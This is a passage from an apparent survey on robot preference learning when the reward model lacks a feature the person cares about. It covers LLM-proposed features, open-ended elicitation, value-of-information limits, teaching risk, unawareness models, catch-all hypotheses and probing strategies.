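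However, step 5 relied on information that a real robot would not have. The simulation measured how close the two routes were on the true features, including the one the robot lacked. A real robot would need another way to tell that something was still missing. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the new route, but the robot would then again depend on someone watching.

A proposed feature can also match a demonstration without being the one the person cares about. If a harmless cup stands beside the laptop, as in the tests by Ngui and colleagues, GPT-4o could propose distance from the cup instead of distance from the laptop, and the new route would still match. The language model's prior then determines which feature it proposes.

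Handa and colleagues suggest adding features when the program's uncertainty increases. This could fail when a feature is missing, because the program can still become certain of a wrong weight. A sign of poor fit, such as a low $\beta$ or a failed predictive check, would be a better reason to ask the language model for a feature. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the language model decides when a new feature is needed by checking whether the current features already cover the person's typed correction. This method needs no threshold for $\beta$, but it works only when the person types a correction.

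### Applying an old preference to new objects

A feature can also be missing because a new object appears, such as the phone in the previous section. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles this without changing the feature list. GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with routes from a basic planner, such as the shortest paths, and writes one sentence describing the person's goal. For the coffee task, the goal might be to avoid carrying liquids near water-sensitive electronics.

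When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether it plays the same part in that aim as an object from training. If so, the robot treats the phone as if it were a laptop. If not, it treats the object as a distractor. With $f$ for this substitution, the reward of a new route $\xi'$ is

$$\tilde R(\xi') = R_w\bigl(f(\xi')\bigr),$$

where the features and weights inside $R_w$ stay as they were.

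Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the reward picked the route the person would prefer. Their method beat the next best method by 20 percent when the robot packed a bag or stored things in a drawer, and by 7 percent when it carried a mug or swept up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or through a language model that had not first inferred an aim. For instance, matching by name confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush when the aim was to pack art supplies.

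The method applies to other objects a preference the robot already has, but it can't supply a new preference and could even hide one. For example, if the inferred aim concerns liquids and electronics, the robot treats a vase as a distractor, and its arm may pass close to the vase even though the owner is afraid of it being knocked over. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred aim may be too broad or too narrow, and that the robot does not yet hold back when it is unsure.

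### Questions with open answers

A comparison allows only two answers, both about features on the list, while an open question lets people bring up features that aren't on it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 received a short description of the domain and the conversation so far, then wrote the next question, which could be a made-up example to judge, a yes-or-no question or an open one. One question described a person stealing from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant had no problem with this, but added that stealing to get back at the corporation, a motive the question hadn't mentioned, would be different.

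The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on the task, and GPT-4 then predicted their judgments of new cases from the conversation. In every domain, its predictions were better after people answered yes-or-no questions than after they wrote down their preferences unaided, though the difference was not statistically clear in the bread domain. For articles, its predictions were significantly better after open questions than after people labeled examples. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

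These interviews use no feature list, so they can't lose an answer for lack of a matching feature. But GPT-4 keeps no explicit record of how much each consideration matters. In the study by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4 made far better predictions with open questions than with comparisons, but OPEN, which uses comparisons and explicit weights, did better still. Apparently open answers contain more information than comparisons, but explicit weights make better use of the information they get. Handa and colleagues leave combining open questions with explicit weights to future work.

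*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games, a standard model in which a robot helps a person whose goal only the person knows. In the usual version, the goal is fixed and comes from a set that the designer lists in advance. Ma and colleagues replace this with a set of goals that can grow and shrink during the conversation, and call the result an Open-Universe Assistance Game. If someone asks for cake ingredients and later says that the cake is for twelve people and must not contain dairy, each remark adds a goal.

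Ma and colleagues' program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each part of the conversation and to remove those that no longer apply. It then uses the model to compare many pairs of sets. The more likely set in a pair gets two wins and the other gets two losses. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets a loss. The program relies on a set if its share of wins is high enough and based on enough comparisons, and it can ask the person about the others. Giving both sets a loss is useful for finding missing features because it allows every candidate to score badly at once, which can't happen under Bayes' rule. Ma and colleagues did not test whether low scores indicate that the true goal is missing.

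They did test what happens when the right candidate may be missing, using 30 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When the list of 20 candidates was certain to include the right answer, the pairwise method ranked it first every time. When the language model generated ten candidates itself, which might not include the right answer, accuracy fell to 33 percent. Answering directly, without a list, was about as accurate (37 percent). The questions were not about preferences, but the results show how much good ranking depends on having the right candidate.

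In full conversations about groceries, household tasks and programming, at least one version of GOOD did at least as well as programs that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. Language models played the users and scored most of the results. The game's reward is also simple, since it counts the goals that the program has satisfied. A robot can add "keep away from the laptop" to a list of goals, but the count doesn't measure how much speed the person would give up to protect the laptop.

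Questions can sound open even when the topics are fixed. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people described in their own words how a robot should move, but the researchers had told them to talk about route length, distance from people and obstacles, and speed. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a language model writes the questions for an assistant that works on websites, but it must pick each topic from a complete public catalog of attributes.

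Language models may also ask few questions that are only about what a person wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) studied cases where a robot's plan did not match a person's goals. Three language models asked between two and six questions on average, mostly about how the plan related to those goals. For one of the models, fewer than a fifth of the questions were about the goals alone.

### What the proposed list can still lack

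Whether the language model proposes features or asks open questions, the robot still learns weights for a list of features, and that list is a new hypothesis space. The problems caused by a missing feature, including questions that score zero, apply to anything the new list leaves out. The list will often be better than one a designer wrote quickly, but it will tend to leave out different things.

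A language model is likely to leave out features that are personal or local. Suppose one corner of a table wobbles, and its owner wants the cup kept away from that corner. Few texts would lead a language model to suggest this. ALGAE's instructions also tell the model to choose a feature that relates to visible objects, so it is unlikely to propose a bare corner. Peng and colleagues say their method works only where the language model's expectations agree with the desired behavior, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that its method "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Some of the people GPT-4 interviewed for Handa and colleagues noticed something similar. One felt that the chatbot had its own agenda and missed many parts of their input.

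The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because most of the hidden preferences in them were common, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. One of the five household concepts in *MAPLE*, never putting anything on the chairs on the left, was unusual enough to be a real test, but the designers had put it on the list themselves. Simulated users make the problem harder to detect, since a language model that invents a person's preferences probably draws on the same expectations as the model that has to guess them. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions.

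When the language model proposes more features, the robot needs more answers to learn their weights. At one bit per comparison, learning just whether the person likes or dislikes each of 20 features takes at least 20 answers if every combination is equally probable. Irrelevant features also give the robot more ways to explain the data wrongly. In the table of ALGAE's results, listing all features at once did worse than adding them one at a time on every task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested a method that starts with an exhaustive list and has a language model remove what doesn't matter. The method scored 1.00 when the only problem was an irrelevant feature, but 0.43 when the robot also lacked a relevant one.

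Removing features is also risky. The language model that votes on relevance for Merker and colleagues, for example, relies on the same common expectations that shape a proposed list, so it could discount the wobbly corner even if someone had thought to include it. No experiment here measures how often a filter removes a feature that a particular person cares about.

The robot also has to calculate each named feature as a number from what it records. ALGAE could do this because the researchers gave it the positions of the laptop and the person. For the four-legged robot, they told GPT-4o to propose only features that the robot could calculate from a short list of positions and rotations. Code can't calculate a feature if the sensors don't record the necessary information, such as how full the cup is in the earlier example. If the sensors record what is needed but nobody can write the formula,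 a person could teach the feature with feature traces. Language alone also doesn't determine which measurements matter. In tests with a simulated arm, *Masked IRL* (2025) found that a reward network given the instruction as an extra input could still rely on accidental correlations.

Finally, people leave things out. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu. Handa and colleagues asked people to rate how well the chatbot's questions had covered their preferences, before and after they saw the test articles. When GPT-4 had chosen the comparisons, the ratings started high and dropped significantly. People had not noticed the gaps until they saw real articles, and a language model may be no better at noticing them. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision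 Making* (2026), the model that interviews the user also decides when it has enough information, and then writes the rules for later decisions.

In both studies, concrete cases revealed what a general description had left out. If a robot asks "What matters when I carry your coffee?", a person may say only that it shouldn't spill, because keeping it away from the laptop seems too obvious to mention. The same person might object immediately if the robot showed them a route over the laptop and asked what was wrong with it. But the robot would first have to pick that route, and its features give it no reason to pick it.

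## How to value a question about a feature not yet represented

Showing a person a route and asking what is wrong with it takes up their time, and there may be nothing wrong, so the robot has to decide whether to ask. If the question is about a feature already in the reward model, the robot can decide by calculating the expected value of information, but there is no known general way to calculate that value for a feature the model lacks.

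### What the calculation would need

Let $\xi_0$ be the route the robot plans to take now. Suppose an open question $Q$ could lead the person to name a new feature $f$. The robot would add $f$ to its list, learn its weight, and switch to the route $\xi_f$ that is then best. If the question costs $c$, its net value as a way of finding new features is

$$V(Q) = \sum_f P(f \mid Q)\;\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[R(\xi_f) - R(\xi_0)\bigr] - c.$$

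The sum runs over all the new features the person might name, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the expectation under the belief the robot would hold after learning about $f$.

The robot can't evaluate any term of this sum because it has no list of the possible answers and no probabilities for them. It also can't compute $\xi_f$, because it can't yet measure $f$ along any route. If it leaves these terms out, the question's value is $-c$, so it never asks.

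Alarms based on a low $\beta$ don't solve this problem, because they go off only after someone gives answers that the current features explain badly. A decision-relevant method would have to look for a missing feature before then. It would also need a rule for when to stop looking, since no number of fruitless questions proves that the list of features is complete.

Making better use of the robot's own data can't solve this problem either. Suppose two people are judging the three routes past the laptop, and both put a weight of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on closeness to the table. The first doesn't care about the laptop, while the second also puts a weight of 1 on clearance. Both prefer route B to route A, so after asking "A or B?" the robot has the same data about each person. Asking "B or C?" next gains nothing with the first person but could gain 0.9 with the second. Any rule that relies only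 on the robot's data must give that question the same score in both cases. The robot therefore needs an assumption from outside its model about how likely the second kind of person is.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose somebody supplies the numbers. The robot plans to take route B, and there is a 0.1 chance that its list lacks a feature that matters. If so, the right route would gain 0.9. The question "Is anything wrong with this route?" has a 0.5 chance of revealing the feature, and it costs the equivalent of 0.02 units of reward in time and annoyance. The net value is

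$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.02 = 0.025,$$

so the robot should ask. (This assumes that it learns the new feature's weight for free. If it needs one more question at the same price, the value falls only to 0.024, because it rarely has to ask the second question.)

The same numbers also determine when to stop. Each time the person finds nothing wrong, a missing feature becomes less likely:

| Fruitless questions so far | Chance that a feature is missing | Net value of the next question |
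|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.027 | −0.008 |

The robot should give up after two fruitless questions. The table is optimistic because it treats each question as an independent chance of success. A person who overlooked the laptop once will probably overlook it again if the robot repeats the question.

The designer can set the cost, but the robot can't derive the other three numbers from its model. Its belief puts all its probability on weightings of the listed features, leaving zero for a missing feature. It also computes the stake as zero, because the real stake depends on the weight of the feature it lacks. The 0.5 chance depends on whether the person notices the laptop and thinks it worth mentioning, which the robot's model of the person doesn't cover.

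Rough numbers may be good enough. With a stake of 0.9, the question is worth asking if the chance of a missing feature is above 0.044. If the weight on clearance is 5, the stake is 4.9 and a chance of 0.008 is enough. If the robot will make the same trip 100 times and nobody will correct it, the stake of 0.9 grows to 90, and the question is worth asking even if only one feature list in 2,250 is missing a feature. A robot that repeats a task many times should therefore ask at least once under almost any plausible assumption.

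A designer could also estimate the numbers from records of earlier users, which would show how often someone objected for an unlisted reason and how much reward the robot gained by responding. Researchers could estimate the chance that a question reveals a gap by deleting a known feature from the list and counting how many people bring it up. No such estimates appear to exist for robots. Past records would also understate the problem, because they contain only the gaps that somebody noticed.

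### When the robot knows that a feature exists

The calculation becomes possible if the robot knows that the person cares about something and only has to find out what it is. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, studied this case for product recommendations. A shopper wants a "safe" car, but a parent may be thinking of airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast cars may be thinking of brakes and roll bars. The program knows neither the definition of "safe" nor how much safety is worth to this shopper. It models the value of product $x$ as

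$$u(x; w, c) = r(x; w) + w_b\,c(x),$$

where $r$ is the value of the listed attributes, $c(x)$ is 1 if the shopper would call the product safe and 0 otherwise, and $w_b$ is the bonus for safety.

The program considers every definition and every set of weights that fits the answers so far. For each product, it works out the maximum regret, which is the most the shopper could lose by taking that product instead of the best one. It recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret. It can ask "Do you consider this car safe?" or have the shopper compare two cars. To choose, it splits the regret into a part due to the unknown definition and a part due to the unknown weights, and asks about the larger part.

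The method would change what the robot does in the three-route example. Suppose the robot knows that the person wants a "safe" route, that any of the three routes might be safe, and that safety is worth between 0 and 1. After the answer "B over A", C might still be safe and B unsafe, so the maximum regret of route B is 0.9 instead of zero, and the robot has a reason to ask whether B and C are safe. If the person says that only C is safe, the robot switches to C, whose maximum regret is 0.1. It could then ask "B or C?" to remove the remaining doubt.

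In simulations by Boutilier and colleagues, products had 20 yes-or-no attributes, and the unknown feature was a combination of up to five of them. The strategy that switched between the two kinds of question halved the maximum regret in about 12 questions and found the best product after about 30, on average. With combinations of up to ten attributes, the strategy took 100 questions to cut the maximum regret to about a sixth of its starting value.

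These results depend on the designer's assumptions that exactly one feature was unknown, that it was a combination of listed attributes, and that the bonus was at most 10. In the laptop example, the regret of 0.9 likewise depends on the assumption that safety is worth at most 1. Boutilier and colleagues also exclude features that catalog attributes cannot define, such as whether a car is beautiful.

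A program can also construct candidate features without being told that one exists. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) builds them as logical formulas over catalog attributes. For example, a house buyer might want a garden only if there is no park nearby. The program considers all formulas up to a certain size and favors explanations that use few of them. This covers many preferences that a plain weighted sum would miss, but a formula can't refer to an attribute that isn't in the catalog.

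### Measuring how much a learner cannot see

Someone who knows both the person's true reward and the robot's list can calculate how much the robot's blind spots could cost. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, call their measure the teaching risk. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, scaled so that the vector has length one, and let the matrix $M$ turn the true features into whatever the learner observes. The teaching risk is

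$$\rho(M; w^*) = \max_{\|v\| \le 1,\; Mv = 0} \langle w^*, v\rangle.$$

The vectors $v$ with $Mv = 0$ are changes in the true features that the learner can't see. The risk is the most that such a change of length one can alter the true reward. If the learner observes some features and not others, the risk is the length of the unobserved part of $w^*$. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 before scaling to length one, and the robot lacks the third feature, the risk is $1/\sqrt{1.5} = 0.82$. The risk is zero if the robot observes every feature that matters and one if it observes none of them.

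Haug and colleagues prove that a learner who imitates a teacher's policy $\pi^T$ with a policy $\pi^L$ has a true reward that satisfies

$$|R(\pi^T) - R(\pi^L)| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho\, D.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the two policies differ in the features the learner sees, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two policies in the true features. The number $\sigma$ accounts for distortion and equals 1 if the learner sees its features unchanged. If the person demonstrates route C and the robot takes route B, the bound on the loss is about 1.40 in the example's units, while the actual loss is 0.9. In experiments on grids, the bound was also generally too pessimistic, and learners often did well despite a fairly high teaching risk.

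Haug and colleagues tested a teacher that used this measure to decide what to teach, repeatedly adding whichever available feature reduced the risk most. Across 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, learners did better with this teacher than with one that added features at random. They did slightly better still with a teacher that simulated the learner and added the feature that led to the best performance, but that teacher took much longer and had to know how the learner learned.

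Good demonstrations can't make up for the missing features. In one example, an agent moves along a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, but the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy by heading right, the learner can head left and still match everything it sees in the demonstration. The teacher avoids this worst outcome by demonstrating a poorer policy that stays near the middle.

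A robot can't calculate its own teaching risk, because the calculation requires $w^*$, which includes the weight of the feature it lacks. A person could roughly estimate the risk, without knowing the robot's algorithm, by reading its list of features and judging how much of what they care about is absent. However, Haug and colleagues tested only simulated teachers that knew the true weights exactly.

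### Exploring for what is unknown

Another line of work gives the agent an action used only to discover new actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting in a changing world, to agents who know they may be unaware of some actions. For instance, a first-time player of a video game may not know all the moves, but can "explore", which either reveals a new move or wastes a turn.

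The discovery probability $D(j,t)$ is the chance that the $t$-th attempt to find a hidden action succeeds after $t-1$ failures, when $j$ actions remain hidden. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior if $D(1,t)$ is always below 1 and the sum $\sum_t D(1,t)$ is finite. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm can guarantee it, and the time this takes depends on how fast the sum grows.

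Their example of failure also applies to questions. Suppose the chance of a discovery on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, which falls from 0.25 on the first attempt to 0.11 on the second and 0.06 on the third. The probability of having found nothing after $t$ attempts is then $(t+2)/(2t+2)$, which is 0.55 after ten attempts and never drops below one half. Open questions could behave like this if people first mention whatever comes to mind and then have less and less to add.

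Under the algorithm's stopping rule, the agent explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to at least $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is a limit on the number of states and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, $\delta = 0.05$ and a constant discovery probability of 0.5, the agent stops after nine attempts. The agent doesn't need to know how many actions are hidden, but it does need the discovery probability, which Halpern and colleagues treat as an input.

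On a single trip, the rule would lose the coffee robot more reward than it could gain. Nine fruitless questions would lower the reward by 0.18, while even a perfect search would gain only $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ on average. Halpern and colleagues judge an agent by its average reward over a long time, so a limited period of exploration hardly affects the result. They also assume that the agent can try a new action and observe its reward, but a robot that learns of a new feature still has to ask how much it matters. A later paper, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), applies the model to robots with a vast number of possible motions, only a few of them useful, and success again depends on $D(1,t)$.

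In the method of Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, the agent discovers things by talking to an expert. The agent may lack actions as well as variables, which are the facts it uses to describe a situation. New ones come up in three ways:

- If the agent performs badly enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to the agent.
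- If two pieces of advice contradict each other in what looks like the same situation, the agent asks which variable differed.
- If no reward function over the known variables fits the rewards so far, the agent asks for another variable that affects the reward.

A robot that learns from comparisons could borrow the question about contradictions. If someone prefers route A to route B and route C to route A, and no speed weight explains both choices, the robot could ask what C has that the other routes lack. This is easier to answer than a general question about what matters. But like the alarms, this question has to wait for evidence, because the robot can ask it only after a contradiction.

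Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to the level the expert tolerates, provided that every variable matters to the best policy. In one test, a robot that had to fetch coffee started out knowing only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. With the expert's help, it learned to do the task well. When the expert was more tolerant, the robot never found out about the umbrella, which would have kept it dry but added little reward.

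The expert knows the true reward, watches the agent, and speaks up only when the loss exceeds the expert's tolerance, so this tolerance replaces the stake in the value calculation. The method also assumes that the expert is never wrong and that the agent observes exact rewards. Under these assumptions, a single piece of evidence that doesn't fit the model proves that the model is missing something, which would not be true with noisy comparisons.

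### A hypothesis called "something else"

The catch-all hypothesis, as philosophers call it, states only that none of the listed hypotheses is true. A robot could give it a probability of 0.1 and divide the other 0.9 among the weightings it knows. This would supply the first number in the invented example.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, explain the need for a catch-all hypothesis with the example of a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five dishes test positive. This result is more than three million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, so with only these two hypotheses, Bayes' rule makes the inspector almost certain that the kitchen is careless. A sensible inspector would wonder whether the test strips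 were contaminated. A robot that can choose only between speed weights is like an inspector who never thinks of the strips.

The trouble starts when the robot tries to update the catch-all. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the probability of the person's answer if "something else" is true:

$$P(q \mid \text{else}) = \sum_h P(q \mid h)\,P(h \mid \text{else}).$$

The sum runs over hypotheses nobody has formulated. A person with an unlisted concern might pick C over B always, never, or some of the time, so the probability could be any number from 0 to 1.

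This number matters a great deal. Suppose the catch-all starts at a probability of 0.1, the robot's model uses $\beta = 1$, and the person picks C over B ten times in a row. The catch-all's probability rises to 0.995 if "something else" means people always pick C, but only to 0.16 if it means they answer at random. If it means they always pick B, the probability falls to zero. An alarm that compares the model with random choice in effect uses the random-answer assumption.

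Barnard, in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a reprint of a 1962 discussion, objected to assigning probabilities to hypotheses at all, because probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities and he denied that anyone can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the probabilities but represent the catch-all by a set of probability functions rather than one. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, they take it out of the catch-all and leave the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, a response to their scheme, proves that it loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner converges on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

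*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson) argues that the standard objections to giving the catch-all a probability fail. On this view, becoming aware of something new means splitting old possibilities into finer ones. Even if de Canson is right, a probability for the catch-all is not enough to value a question. The robot would still need to know how the person would answer and which route would then be best, and it can't rank routes given only "something else".

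The inspector already had the five test results when the idea of the strips came up, and those results still support the new explanation. A robot should likewise save the person's answers and score them again once it has a new feature. If it has wrongly concluded from "C over A" that speed doesn't matter, copying this conclusion into the longer list would preserve the mistake. Scoring the old answer again would let the robot attribute it to clearance instead. This works only if the robot's records of the old routes contain enough information to calculate the new feature.

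### Asking questions that the model considers settled

A designer who can't calculate the value of looking for missing features can still reserve some effort for it. One way is to use a fixed share of the questions, such as one in ten, on pairs for which every remaining hypothesis predicts the same answer, such as "B or C?" These probe questions have little or no value within the model, but a surprising answer would be evidence against the model itself.

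Random probes are inefficient when surprises are rare. If a missing feature reverses the answer for one settled pair in ten, ten probes have a 65 percent chance of including such a pair, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes 29 probes. A robot that reserves two of its 20 questions for probes has only a 19 percent chance. Noisy answers make this worse, since the robot would have to repeat each probe before it could trust a surprise.

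Two changes should help. The robot could always include its planned route, because a flaw in a route it will never take does no harm. It could also pair this route with one that is nearly equal on the listed features but looks very different in the raw recording of positions and objects. If the two routes match exactly on the listed features, the model predicts even odds, and ten identical answers in a row would occur by chance only about once in 500 cases. (The robot should vary the order in which it shows the routes, in case the person simply favors the first one.)

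No published experiment appears to have tested whether reserved probes find missing reward features. Innes and Lascarides's agents similarly took a random action 10% of the time, but the tests didn't separate the effect of those actions from that of the expert's advice. The regression experiments in which random selection beat active selection offer indirect support, since they show that random inputs can limit the damage from a wrong model but not that they can reveal what the model lacks.

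### Showing the plan before acting

The robot could instead show the person its planned motion, on a screen or with an empty cup, and ask whether anything is wrong. This directs the person's attention to the one route that matters. It also gives the robot a natural point to stop asking, since it asks once for each new plan. Campigotto and colleagues point out that people often can't state their preferences until they see a possible result, which is a reason to expect this question to work better than a general one.

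The robot would learn less from approval than from an objection, because someone may accept route B without realizing that route C exists, or may judge only whether the motion is tolerable. Showing B next to a very different route would combine the preview with a probe. A preview also can't reveal problems that it doesn't reproduce, such as motor noise.

The evidence on previews is limited. In the mug study by Merker and colleagues, watching the arm's plan did not improve people's teaching, but the robot had every relevant feature, and people responded with demonstrations instead of objections. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) had already proposed, as future work, showing people what the robot has learned, and linked this to resolving gaps in the hypothesis space together with the person.

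An option that takes less effort is to let people add a comment to any answer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, a study of how to allocate donor hearts. Participants answered about 40 comparisons each and could explain their choices in their own words. Language models that received these explanations predicted the choices no better than a weighted sum of the listed objectives.

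This result supports the weighted sum for those comparisons, but it provides little evidence about whether the list of objectives was complete. Zilberstein and colleagues showed people only each option's values for the listed objectives, so the options gave them no information about an unlisted concern. People are more likely to mention a missing feature in a comment box if they compare full motions or real cases.

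### Staying close to what the person has accepted

The robot can also reduce the harm from a missing feature without finding it. When several routes score about the same on the listed features, the robot could take the one closest to a route the person has demonstrated or approved. If the person once demonstrated route C, staying with it would lower modeled reward by 0.1 and raise true reward by 0.9.

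The reasoning behind the teaching risk supports this rule. The loss from replacing a demonstrated route with another is at most the length of the true weight vector times the distance between the two routes in all the features that matter. A robot that stays close to the demonstration in everything it records will often stay close in the missing feature too. This isn't guaranteed, because a small change in position can have a large effect on a feature the robot doesn't record.

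The permission rule that Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation is similarly cautious, but it covers only features in the robot's description of the world. The rule of staying close to accepted behavior has not been tested on features outside that description, and it depends on demonstrations that cover the current situation. If someone moves the laptop under the demonstrated route, a robot that stays close to that route will carry the coffee over the laptop.
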